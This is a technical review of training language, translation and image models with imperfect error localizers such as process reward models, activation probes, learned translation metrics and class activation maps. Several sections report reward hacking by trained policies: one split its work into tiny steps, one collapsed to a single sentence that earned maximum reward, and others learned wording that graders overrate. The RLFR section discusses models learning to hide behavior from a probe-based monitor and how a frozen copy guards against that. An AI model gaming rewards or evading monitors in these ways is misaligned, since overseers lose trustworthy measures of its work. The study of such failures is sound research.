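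Drawing more samples reduces one kind of labeling error but increases the other. If the model reaches the right answer 10% of the time from some step, the chance that the step gets a hard label of "right" is 57% with 8 continuations and 81% with 16. This increase makes the label more reliable if the step is sound and the rest of the problem is hard, but less reliable if the step is wrong and the model occasionally repairs it.

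*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven sampling models with human labels from PRM800K, a public collection of annotated solutions. The models' labels matched the human labels on only 61.0–66.5% of steps. Larger models did not give better labels. A 32-billion-parameter model matched on 63.1% of steps, while a math-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters matched on 66.5%. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes after a correct step, but it probably also recovers from more wrong steps.

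To correct the labels, Xie and colleagues had a language model examine each successful continuation. If a later step explicitly revised the step being labeled, the continuation no longer counted as a success for that step. Agreement with people rose to 66.7–71.0%. They then trained a PRM and repeatedly replaced any label that was far from the PRM's score. The results on ProcessBench's four sets of problems were as follows.

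| Labels used to train the PRM | Flawed solutions with the first error found | Sound solutions accepted | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 12.6–33.2% | 54.6–92.7% | 30.4 |
| Corrected for repairs | 20.8–55.6% | 55.7–94.5% | 44.3 |
| Also replaced with PRM scores | 32.9–65.5% | 60.5–95.1% | 57.4 |

Nearly all the improvement was on flawed solutions, which suggests that training on the raw labels had mainly made the PRM miss errors or place them at the wrong step. In one solution, a step treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. The PRM trained on raw labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100, while the other two PRMs scored it 42.6 and 35.8.

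Using the raw PRM to pick the best of eight solutions by a 14-billion-parameter model also lowered average accuracy on four benchmarks to 71.5%, from 72.7% for the model's single default answer. The final PRM reached 75.9%, about the same as a majority vote without any PRM (75.8%). None of these PRMs was used to train a policy. Replacing labels with the PRM's own scores could also reinforce a blind spot, and an average score would not reveal it.

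Developers can also discard doubtful labels instead of correcting them. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, studied a dataset of 3.17 million steps from visual reasoning problems. A step was labeled "right" if any of 16 continuations from it succeeded, and only 3.6% of steps were labeled "wrong". In training, steps from which very few continuations succeeded behaved like wrong steps mislabeled as "right". Li and colleagues therefore selected solutions that contained steps with both labels and whose "right" steps had high success rates. For one vision-language model, training on 10% of the dataset, selected this way, worked as well as training on all of it.

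### One boundary from many noisy scores

Liu and colleagues, whose method is called *Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization* (VPPO), keep only one piece of information from the PRM's scores, the location of the first step below 0.8. Each token of a right solution has the value 1. In a wrong solution, tokens before the boundary have the value $\alpha = 0.5$ and the rest have 0. The advantage of token $t$ in solution $i$ is its value minus a group average,

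$$\hat A_{i,t} = A_{i,t} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} \bar A_j$$

where $G$ is the number of solutions in the group and $\bar A_j$ is the mean token value of solution $j$. For an instruction-tuned policy, the method also raises any negative advantage before the boundary to zero.

The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks, in percent. VPPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO without that division is the closest comparison.

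| Policy | GRPO | GRPO, no division | Average step score added to the reward | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 34.0 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 37.0 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 43.3 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

VPPO gained 1.0 to 1.5 points over that closer comparison. Adding the average step score to the outcome reward lowered accuracy for all three policies. Using only a boundary discards most of what the PRM computes, but it also means the policy gains nothing by making a sound step score slightly higher. VPPO also raised the share of AIME problems that the policy solved at least once in 128 attempts, from 53.3% to 59.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model. That fits the idea that rewarding sound openings preserves approaches that have not worked yet.

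Part of the advantage is that VPPO can learn from a group in which every attempt fails. Liu and colleagues prove a benefit in a simplified problem with two choices at each of $H$ steps and a single correct path. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with $H$ under an outcome reward, but roughly in proportion to $H$ when the sound opening of an attempt also earns a reward. The proof assumes that every boundary is placed correctly.

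The policy still learned to exploit the rule. Every token before the first flagged step earned a reward, so the policy split its work into tiny steps to leave less sound text inside the flagged one. One solution to a simple algebra problem had 26 steps. Liu and colleagues responded by withholding the reward from a span of tokens just before the flagged step, equal in length to the prompt. The number of steps then stayed stable, and average accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter base model rose from 34.4% to 35.4%.

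### A boundary one step early or late

Suppose all four attempts at a problem fail. One of them has six steps of equal length, and its first error is in step 4. The other three go wrong halfway through, and the PRM places their boundaries correctly. Leaving out the withheld stretch, the VPPO formula gives the six-step solution these advantages:

| Boundary | Steps 1–2 (sound) | Step 3 (sound) | Step 4 (first error) | Steps 5–6 |
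|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| One step early | +0.27 | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| One step late | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.23 | −0.27 |
| No error found | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.19 |

A late boundary rewards the error as strongly as the sound steps. An early boundary penalizes step 3, which is sound and which plain GRPO would have neither rewarded nor penalized here, since it gets no signal from a group of failures. An early boundary therefore does some harm, although Liu and colleagues describe it as benign. It is still a milder problem than a late one, because the error is penalized. Raising the PRM's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 halved the share of late boundaries and more than doubled the share of early ones.

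The harm also depends on how often the policy succeeds. If the other three attempts had been right, a late boundary would have given step 4 an advantage of −0.33 instead of −0.81, so training would still have discouraged the error, but less strongly. A late boundary makes an error more likely when the group average is below 0.5, as it is on problems the policy usually fails. PRMs are also least reliable on these problems. In the ProcessBench results that Xie and colleagues report, the PRM used in VPPO found the first error in 72% of flawed grade-school solutions but in about 55% of flawed olympiad solutions.

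Withholding the reward just before the boundary probably helps here too. If the boundary is slightly late, the stretch without reward may include the step that contains the error. When the boundary is right, though, this penalizes more of the correct text.

### A critic as the localizer

CAPO replaces the PRM with a prompted critic. Xie and colleagues (not the team that studied Monte Carlo labels) used critics with 70 or 72 billion parameters to train policies with 1 to 7 billion, and gave the critic the correct answer as a reference. Each token gets a reward of 2 if the final answer is right, and loses 1 if it belongs to a step the critic flagged. The researchers collected either one critique or four, and tried several voting rules for combining the four. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on three or four mathematics benchmarks.

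| Policy | Supervised training only | GRPO | CAPO, one critique | CAPO, all four agree | CAPO, at least two of four agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 12.5 | 13.4 | 13.9 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.9 | 28.8 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3-3B | 18.4 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3 | 31.2 | 34.4 | 33.7 | 34.8 |

CAPO beat GRPO in all but one of these comparisons. For both Qwen policies, however, GRPO did no better than the supervised training that preceded it, and the learning rates were very low (2 × 10⁻⁸ for the larger policy). Some of CAPO's lead on those policies may come from its denser signal rather than from locating errors well.

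Requiring all four critiques to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses. It worked best for the two smallest policies, while looser rules worked better for the other two. For Qwen2.5-7B, even the loosest rule, which flags a step if any one critique does, gave 35.0%. These differences are small and some of the benchmarks are short, so the results don't establish whether misses or false alarms do more harm.

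The size of the penalty had a clearer effect. When Xie and colleagues raised it from 1 to 5 for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, accuracy on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, fell from 23.9% to 16.6%. Outputs became longer and the average reward per token rose, because the policy had learned to write long runs of simple, correct steps. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues raised $\alpha$ to 0.9 in VPPO, making correct opening steps worth nearly as much as a right answer, average accuracy dropped to 33.0%, slightly below GRPO. In both methods, the step-level signal helped only when the final answer had clearly more weight in the reward.

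### Wrong steps in right solutions

VPPO uses its PRM only on failed solutions. If a solution reaches the right answer despite a wrong step, that step earns full credit, as it would without a localizer. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this *positive-credit contamination* in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*. They had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in above-average outputs during the first 50 GRPO updates of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. At each checkpoint they examined, between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens were inside such errors. The problem persists across these checkpoints, but its severity is unclear because these are counts rather than rates.

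Lou and colleagues built a synthetic task, a sequence of decisions in which the best action at each step was known. They compared giving each step credit for its own reward with giving all steps the same credit for the whole sequence. Step-level credit did better in every setting, and its advantage grew with longer sequences, fewer good actions and smaller groups, conditions that also make long reasoning problems hard. This is the strongest argument for using a localizer, although the step-level credit in the experiment was always correct.

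CAPO gives a flagged step in a correct solution a reward of 1 instead of 2. It then subtracts the group's average reward per token, so the step becomes less likely only if that average is above 1. On problems that the policy usually fails, the average is below 1, and a wrong step becomes more likely even when it is flagged.

Lou and colleagues use no separate localizer. They treat a token as suspicious if it surprised the policy more than the policy's general uncertainty at that point would explain. With $p$ as the probability the policy gave the token and $H$ as the *entropy*, the average surprise over all the tokens it could have written, the score is

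$$r = -\log p - H + \log \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ (unrelated to VPPO's) is a constant between 0 and 1. Say that it is 0.5 and that a token had a probability of 5%. If the policy had put the other 95% on a single alternative, $r$ is about 2.1 and the token loses part of its positive credit. If the policy had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, $r$ is −0.7 and the token keeps all of it. Penalties in failed outputs stay the same.

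The method raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 28.6% with GRPO to 31.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 40.6% to 43.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model. Giving less weight to all low-probability tokens reached 29.6% and 41.7%, so the comparison with local uncertainty seems to matter. But the method misses confident errors. If the policy writes "20 − 12 = 9" with high confidence, the wrong token isn't surprising, so it keeps its full credit.

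### Penalties that fall on the aftermath

Other methods use uncertainty to decide which tokens matter most, on the theory that a reasoning model is uncertain at important decisions. In *ACPO*, Xie, You and colleagues (2026) checked where uncertainty rises in failed solutions. They sampled eight solutions to each of 60 AIME problems and paired right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Two language models proposed the location of the first error in each wrong solution, and a person verified it.

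Before the error, the right and wrong solutions had similar entropy. After it, entropy rose in the wrong solutions and stayed fairly stable in the right ones. A penalty proportional to uncertainty would therefore fall mostly on the uncertain text after an error and only lightly on the error itself. In a mask, this would act like a consistently late boundary. The sample is small. Only eight problems had both right and wrong solutions, and the 91 pairs reuse the same 64 solutions.

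ACPO gives more credit to uncertain choices in successful solutions and penalizes confident choices in failed ones more heavily. Across six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 35.2% accuracy with ACPO, compared with 31.5% with the method it modifies. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 36.4%, compared with 33.5%.

Results for the individual parts support the explanation less. On AIME 2024, moving only the penalties toward confident tokens lowered accuracy from 29.1% to 27.7%, although a difference that small could be chance on 30 problems. Changing both credit and penalties gave 30.3%, and adding a correction to the gradients gave 34.3%. Confidence is also a poor indicator of where an error is, because a policy also assigns high probability to the tokens in most sound steps. In the notebook solution, "4 × 3 = 12" would probably receive one of the heaviest penalties.

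### When step scores are the only reward

VPPO and CAPO both keep the answer key in the reward, but *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2024 problems with a PRM's score as the only reward. It used two PRMs. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance of eventual success, and the reward was its score for the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM is designed to find the first wrong step, and the reward was its lowest score for any step.

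They also tested 7-billion-parameter versions of both PRMs by editing solutions and recording the average change in the score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Skywork | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.15 | −0.78 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.45 | −0.85 |
| Remove the question | −0.20 | −0.07 |

Both PRMs' scores correctly stayed about the same when only the wording changed. But Skywork's scores also barely changed in response to unfounded assumptions, and Qwen's hardly depended on whether the question was included.

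With a smaller Skywork PRM as the reward, the policy's score climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but its accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The policy wrote elaborate solutions that were wrong. To measure how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the score on these problems from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain. Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered their scores by only about 0.02, so the policy seems to have learned phrasing that the PRM scores too highly. The other 57% of the gain may include credit for false claims that the PRM scores highly in any wording. It isn't necessarily evidence of better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero.

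With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The PRM correctly found no wrong step in that sentence. A perfect first-error finder would have given it the same score, so better recall would not have prevented this collapse. The fault was in the reward, which was given for avoiding errors rather than for solving the problem. In the Skywork run, by contrast, the PRM gave high scores to wrong solutions, so a more accurate PRM might have helped.

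The policy in these runs was weak. Its 3.3% accuracy amounts to one right answer on 30 problems, so the PRM could do little more than rank wrong solutions. The experiment shows how far a PRM's reward can rise without any gain in accuracy, but not whether the same reward would ruin a policy that often succeeds.

VPPO improved its policies with the same Qwen PRM. Its policies were larger and its training problems easier, so the reward rule may not explain the whole difference. But the rule does stop policies from earning reward this way, because VPPO counts a sentence with no answer as a failure, and if the PRM finds no error in a failed output, every token in it has the value 0.

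## Training language models on flagged factual errors

In mathematics, an answer key can reveal a wrong solution even when the localizer misses the wrong step. A biography or an account of a court case has no answer key and can contain dozens of claims. A web search can settle many of them, but searching for every claim in every output would make reinforcement learning far too slow and expensive. Developers instead train a localizer on a sample of checked claims and rely on its predictions when training the language model.

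### From a flagged claim to a reward

Prasad and colleagues applied their method, *reinforcement learning from feature rewards* (RLFR), to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, using about 20,000 questions that call for long, detailed answers. To get labels for the probes, they had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, list the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and look each one up on the web twice. They treated a claim as true or false only if both checks agreed. An average answer contained about 65 claims, of which 42 were true, 15 false and the rest unclear.

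The first probe finds the claims, and the second flags those to which it assigns at least a 70% probability of being false. The policy then maintains, retracts or corrects each flagged claim in a short response that could follow it in the text. A third probe scores corrections and a fourth scores retractions. Both were trained on Gemini's grades of earlier attempts.

Since only these responses earn a reward, a missed claim produces no training example. A miss therefore does less harm here than in a pipeline that rewards unflagged text.

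Retracting a claim only requires identifying it as doubtful, while correcting it also requires supplying the truth. The policy learned to retract, the easier skill, first. After 60 of the 360 training steps, it correctly retracted about half of the false claims that the monitor (the first two probes) had caught, but it fixed fewer than 3%. Prasad and colleagues had anticipated this. They cut the reward for retractions by about a third and added a penalty that grew whenever retractions exceeded 40% of responses. By the end of training, the policy fixed 17% of the caught claims and correctly retracted another 36%, compared with 4% and 13% before training.

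Running the reward probes for the first 300 steps cost about \$3,800. Grading every response with Gemini would have cost about \$344,000 in web searches alone.

### Why the reward probes read a frozen copy

Training a model against a detector can teach it to hide a behavior from the detector instead of stopping the behavior. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The policy writes a response, the frozen copy processes that text, and the probes read the copy's activations. A change in the policy's own activations therefore affects the reward only if it changes the text.

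After training, the researchers compared which of 32 candidate responses the probes chose when reading activations from the frozen copy and from the trained policy. In both cases, the chosen responses handled about 55% of the caught claims well, so training had apparently not disguised the relevant activations. The researchers conclude that learning the behavior was easier for the policy than evading the probes, but add that more optimization could change this.

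A frozen copy doesn't stop the policy from finding wording that the probes overrate. Gemini's grades also improved, so the policy did more than exploit the probes. But some of the successes are weak. In one response that Gemini graded as fixed, the policy replaced an invented citation by stating that numerous studies support the same general point.

The source of the reward made a large difference. When the untrained model wrote 256 candidate responses, those chosen with the probes handled 34% of the caught claims well, while those chosen by asking Gemma to score the candidates in words handled only 22% well. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's own verbal scores made the policy state more falsehoods.

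### What the 58% reduction contains

In validation, the probe that judges claims had an AUC of 0.94, and the other three had 0.88. (The *AUC* is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.) In use, the monitor had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of only 0.56. A high AUC is compatible with a low recall because AUC averages over all thresholds, while recall depends on the chosen one. Validation also gave the second probe claims that Gemini had already located, whereas in use the first probe has to find them.

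The headline result is a 58% reduction in false claims. It applies to the whole system, with the monitor running, the best of 32 responses chosen each time, and the response left in the answer while the policy continues writing. The results for three random seeds give these averages per answer:

| Setting | False claims | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.5 | 10.9 | 6.6 |
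| Trained model, responses kept out of the text | 15.8 | 9.6 | 6.2 |
| Trained model, responses left in the text | 9.6 | 5.4 | 4.2 |

The trained weights account for 10 percentage points of the reduction, from 17.5 to 15.8 false claims per answer. Another 35 points come from leaving responses in the text, because the policy then makes fewer false claims in what follows. The last 13 points come from the responses themselves, which resolve 3.1 of the remaining false claims per answer but make 0.9 true ones false, leaving 7.4 false claims.

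Much of the 35-point effect seems to come from the interruption itself, regardless of its quality. When the untrained model wrote the responses, only 21% resolved the error, but leaving them in the text still reduced false claims by 26%. Answers with responses in them also contained about 7% fewer claims overall, which accounts for a small part of the reduction.

The monitor's misses limit how many false claims the policy can fix or retract. Of 100 false claims that the trained policy makes, the monitor catches 56. The policy fixes 22% of those and correctly retracts 36%, so it handles about 32 well. Of the other 68, the monitor misses 44 and the policy handles 24 badly. Better recall alone would not be enough. The policy would handle 58 well if the monitor caught all 100 and its responses were no better than now, and 56 if it responded perfectly to the current flags.

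### Missed claims fell too, but more slowly

The table allows a rough test for a learned gap. With responses kept out of the text, training reduced the false claims that the monitor catches by 12% and those it misses by 6.5%. The missed claims fell less in all three seeds. Uneven recall would produce this pattern if training on one kind of error also reduced other kinds somewhat. The result is only suggestive, because the monitor read the trained model's activations in one case and the untrained model's in the other, which may have changed its recall.

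Errors the localizer missed made up a larger share of the total but did not become more common. Leaving the responses in the text reduced them further, to 4.2 per answer, 37% below the untrained model. An imperfect localizer helped even with errors it did not flag, probably because a few visible corrections made the policy more careful in general.

Prasad and colleagues don't report whether the missed claims are of the same type. Their test questions cover biography, medicine, law and academic citations, and recall could differ greatly among these without affecting the average much.

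These results could also miss errors that Gemini does not recognize. Gemini labeled the claims used to train the probes, and it evaluated the final answers with the same prompts and tools. If it tends to accept a certain kind of falsehood, the probes learn to accept it too, and the evaluation counts it as true. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, but they do not report how often their judgments matched Gemini's. The 58% reduction therefore applies only to false claims that Gemini can recognize, and only an independent evaluation could show how many others remain.

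### False alarms passed straight through

Training also removed a safeguard against the monitor's false alarms. When the monitor flagged a true claim, the model maintained the claim 37% of the time before training and about 0.1% of the time afterward.

The policy learned to treat every flag as correct because maintaining a claim earned no reward, even if the claim was true. The reward probes had also been trained only on responses to false claims, so they had no examples of needless corrections.

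This makes it riskier to raise recall by lowering the 0.7 threshold. A lower threshold would catch more false claims, but nearly every additional false alarm would lead the policy to retract or "correct" something true. In about 3% of answers with responses left in the text, an early wrong response also disrupted the rest of the answer. In one, the policy wrote that it didn't know of a real Supreme Court case the user had asked about, then alternated between describing the case and retracting what it had written.

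Side effects were small. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by at most one point, and the score on the tenth, a broad knowledge test called MMLU, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

### Masking sentences in pairs of answers

*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a localizer to choose which sentences a model learns from. It modifies *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. If the preferred answer contains a false sentence, ordinary DPO encourages that sentence along with the rest.

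A learned annotator called ANAH-v2 labels each sentence $s_i$ with $a_i = 1$ if it is false and $a_i = 0$ if it is true. The answer with the larger share of true sentences becomes the preferred answer $w$, and one with a smaller share becomes the rejected answer $l$. The loss then includes only the true sentences of $w$ and the false sentences of $l$:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{i:\,a^w_i=0} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s^w_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s^w_i)} - \beta \sum_{j:\,a^l_j=1} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s^l_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s^l_j)}\Big)$$

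Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. Each probability also depends on the question and the earlier sentences. The annotator's mistakes have different effects in the two answers:

| Sentence | In the preferred answer | In the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| True, not flagged | Encouraged | Ignored |
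| False, flagged | Ignored | Discouraged |
| False, missed | Encouraged | Ignored |
| True, flagged by mistake | Ignored | Discouraged |

A missed error does more harm here than in RLFR, because training can encourage the falsehood. An answer whose errors the annotator overlooks also gets a higher score, which can make it the preferred one.

The method still worked better than ordinary DPO. Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 8,000 questions and tested it on new questions from the same dataset, using both ANAH-v2 and FactScore, a separate measure that counts individual facts.

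| Model | True sentences (ANAH-v2) | True facts (FactScore) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| Ordinary DPO | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% |

ANAH-v2 counted 66% fewer false sentences with the mask, while FactScore counted only 13% fewer false facts. ANAH-v2 also made the training labels, so its figure probably overstates the gain. FactScore may understate the gain because it gives every model a low score on these questions.

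On biography writing, a task not in the training data, the share of true facts rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. But the answers became much shorter. False facts per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, and true facts fell from 16.8 to 12.2. The mask gives no credit for completeness, and the share of true facts doesn't measure what an answer leaves out.

Gu and colleagues also tested how far the corrections spread to other topics. They split the training topics into a group near the test topics and a group far from them, as measured by the model's own representations. Training on the near group gave a score of 73.4%. Training on the far group gave 68.9%, which was still a gain of almost 20 points, so a localizer that is weak on some topics may still indirectly improve the model on those topics. But ANAH-v2 was the only grader in this experiment, so a falsehood that it tends to miss would not count against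 either group.

### Rewards from predicted translation errors

xCOMET, a learned error localizer for machine translation, marks spans of a translation as errors and rates each one as minor, major or critical. Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, gave every word a reward based on these ratings. They tried several scales for converting ratings into rewards in English-to-French translation and measured quality with COMET-22, a related metric that gives one score per translation.

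| Scale | No error | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | – | – | – | – | 86.0 |
| Right or wrong | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.9 |
| Standard severity weights | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 86.0 |
| Graded rewards | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.2 |
| Graded penalties | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.9 |

Only the graded rewards improved on supervised training. Ramos and colleagues credit the gradual steps between severities, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the graded penalties have gradual steps too. On the best scale, a critical error should earn 1, but if xCOMET misses it, it earns 8, the same as a correct word. Such misses are probably common. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that detecting errors accurately and balancing precision and recall remain problems in translation.

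Comparing word-level rewards with a single xCOMET score per translation tests whether locating the errors helped. In English-to-German translation, the model trained with word-level rewards scored higher on all four learned metrics, including COMET-22, where it scored 88.3 versus 87.2. Two professional translators who rated 200 of the test items did not rate its translations higher. Their average ratings were 61.5 for word-level rewards, 62.2 for one score per translation and 59.4 for supervised training alone.

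A second human evaluation used a different model and included much longer texts. The version trained with word-level rewards scored 82.6, which was 2.3 points higher than the version trained with one score per translation. The gap was larger for longer texts, where locating the errors plausibly matters more.

### When the training metric also grades the result

The translators' ratings suggest that learned metrics can overrate a system trained using a related metric. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this *metric interference* and measures it in two settings without reinforcement learning, one where a metric selected the training data and one where it chose the best of 20 candidate translations.

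Interference was stronger when the metric was used to choose among candidate translations. Choosing English-to-Chinese translations with COMET-22 raised the COMET-22 score from 87.2 to 88.4. But the score on BLEURT, another learned metric, fell from 72.9 to 72.6, and the score on chrF, which counts overlapping characters, fell from 43.2 to 39.8. Even translations whose chrF score didn't change gained almost 2 points on COMET-22. Without interference, a gain of that size would mean that people prefer the new system about 95% of the time.

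Evaluating with a different metric helps only a little, because learned metrics often share training data and architecture. When BLEURT was used to choose translations, COMET-22 scores were also distorted, though less than BLEURT's own. At the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), a system that used COMET-22 to choose its translations ranked first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to human ratings.

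Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the inflated score by predicting it from several other metrics, using translations that no metric had influenced. Among the strongest systems, this raised agreement with human rankings only from 0.678 to 0.685. Replacing COMET-22 with a single other metric gave at most 0.652. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, the WMT organizers Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn that their automatic ranking may favor systems that use metrics to choose their outputs, and say that human evaluation will replace it.

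Interference may be milder when metrics select training data than when they choose among finished outputs. Each metric favored the system trained on the data it had selected, but most metrics still showed an improvement from selection. Gu and colleagues also found that training on a metric's own verdicts can raise its score less than training on a better signal. An earlier DPO method trained on FactScore's verdicts scored 22.7% on FactScore, slightly below the 23.4% for ordinary DPO trained on ANAH-v2's verdicts.

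RLFR has a similar overlap, since its probes were trained on labels from Gemini, which also graded the results. Using the probes to choose among 32 responses accounts for little of the reported reduction in errors, which is still about 57% with a single response. The overlap remains in the training itself, and no second grader measured its effect there.

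## Training image models on heatmaps and class activation maps

Images allow a cleaner test of a localizer's mistakes than text does, because people can outline every object in a photo and compare the outlines with what a model learned. The best-measured case is *semantic segmentation*, labeling every pixel with the object it belongs to. Outlining is slow. *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?* (2026) reports that detailed labels for Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, take about 90 minutes per image, and coarse ones take 7 minutes.

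*Weakly supervised* segmentation avoids most of the work of labeling pixels by hand. It starts from labels for whole images, such as "this photo contains a sheep". A localizer then estimates which pixels show the sheep, and its output trains the segmentation model. Because this localizer marks objects instead of errors, a miss is an object pixel left unmarked and a false alarm is a marked background pixel.

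### Why the map marks a sheep's head

The usual localizer is a *class activation map*, taken from an ordinary image classifier. The classifier's last convolutional layer produces a grid of features, with $f_k(x,y)$ as the value of feature $k$ at position $(x,y)$. If $w_k^c$ is the weight that the classifier gives to feature $k$ when scoring class $c$, the map is

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(x,y)$$

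The developer sets negative values to zero, divides by the largest value, and counts everything above a threshold as part of the object.

In the standard design, the classifier's score for a class is the average of $M_c$ over the whole image. Suppose the grid has 100 cells, and the sheep's head fills 10 of them and the rest of its body fills 40. A map with the value 10 on the head and 0 elsewhere averages 1, and so does a map with the value 2 on the whole sheep and 0 elsewhere. Because both maps give the same score, training does not favor the one that covers the whole animal.

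The need to tell classes apart can even favor a map that covers only part of an object. *Extracting Class Activation Maps from Non-Discriminative Features as well* (Chen and Sun, 2023) describes a photo of a bus in which the map for "bus" left out the bus's upper and front parts. Those parts lit up in the maps for "car" and "train", so they were of little use for recognizing a bus.

A classifier can therefore perform well with almost any map. Yang, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Weakly Supervised Co-training with Swapping Assignments for Semantic Segmentation*, trained classifiers while pushing their maps toward human-drawn outlines, pushing them toward random noise, or leaving them unguided. Every classifier named the objects with a precision above 97%, even though the noise ruined one classifier's maps.

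### Weak activation and the choice of threshold

The missing parts are often present in the map at low values. In *Inferring the Class Conditional Response Map for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, Sun, Zhang and Barnes (2021) counted every pixel with any positive activation on PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard set of photos with 20 kinds of object. These pixels covered 84% of the true object area. The maps that Chen and Sun measured covered 65% with an ordinary threshold. The two studies used different classifiers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the threshold removes much of the missing area.

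Lowering the threshold only partly helps, because parts of the background also have weak activation. Chen and Sun give the example of a bird whose head has an activation of 130 and whose tail has an activation of 35. Dividing by the maximum gives the tail a value of 0.27, close to that of the background. Their alternative groups the features of many bird photos into clusters, such as heads and tails, and compares each position with every cluster separately, which raises the tail's value to 0.83.

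Segmentation researchers score maps and models by *mean intersection over union* (mIoU). For each class, they divide the number of pixels in both the prediction and the human outline by the number in either one, then average over the classes. *Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) computed this score at every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Ordinary maps reached 46.5% at the best threshold but averaged only 26.8% across all thresholds. A new method that evens out activation within regions of similar features reached 60.1% and averaged 38.4%.

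These best-case scores are higher than a developer with only image labels could expect, because Chen and Sun followed the common practice of using human outlines of the training images to choose the threshold. The averages also hide large differences between classes. Cai and Abhayaratne's method raised the score for sheep from 55.3% to 81.1%, but for chairs only from 24.1% to 31.3%.

### From map to label to trained model

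Most developers refine the raw map before training on it, usually by spreading labels from pixels labeled with high confidence to similar neighbors until they reach a likely boundary. The result is a *pseudo-label*, a full set of pixel labels used as ground truth to train the segmentation model.

A miss does more harm here than in a masked update, because if the map misses a sheep's leg, the model is trained to label that leg as background. To see how much of this harm reaches the final model, Chen and Sun replaced the ordinary maps in several existing pipelines with their own, more complete ones. These pipelines include IRN, which learns where class boundaries lie, and the later AMN, which was designed to depend less on the threshold. The scores are mIoU on PASCAL VOC, in percent.

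| Pipeline | Maps | Raw map | Refined pseudo-label | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRN | Ordinary | 48.8 | 66.5 | 63.5 |
| IRN | More complete | 54.9 | 71.2 | 68.6 |
| AMN | Ordinary | 62.1 | 72.2 | 69.5 |
| AMN | More complete | 65.3 | 72.7 | 70.1 |

In all four rows, the trained model scores within about three points of its pseudo-labels, though the two scores are measured on different images. The model's quality depends mostly on its labels and less on the raw map, because refinement repairs many of the map's gaps. In AMN, a 3.2-point improvement in the map shrank to 0.6 points in the trained model, while in IRN most of the improvement remained.

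Yang and colleagues report that a comparable network trained on human outlines scores 77.6%. By that measure, imperfect localization lowered the IRN model's score by about 14 points with ordinary maps and 9 with the more complete ones.

### Side effects of expanding and erasing

Expanding a map to cover whole objects also spreads it onto the area around them. Chen and Sun measured this by adding their clusters in two stages.

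| Map | Recall | Precision | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.2% | 65.0% | 48.8% |
| Object clusters added | 76.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Background clusters also subtracted | 77.2% | 64.9% | 54.9% |

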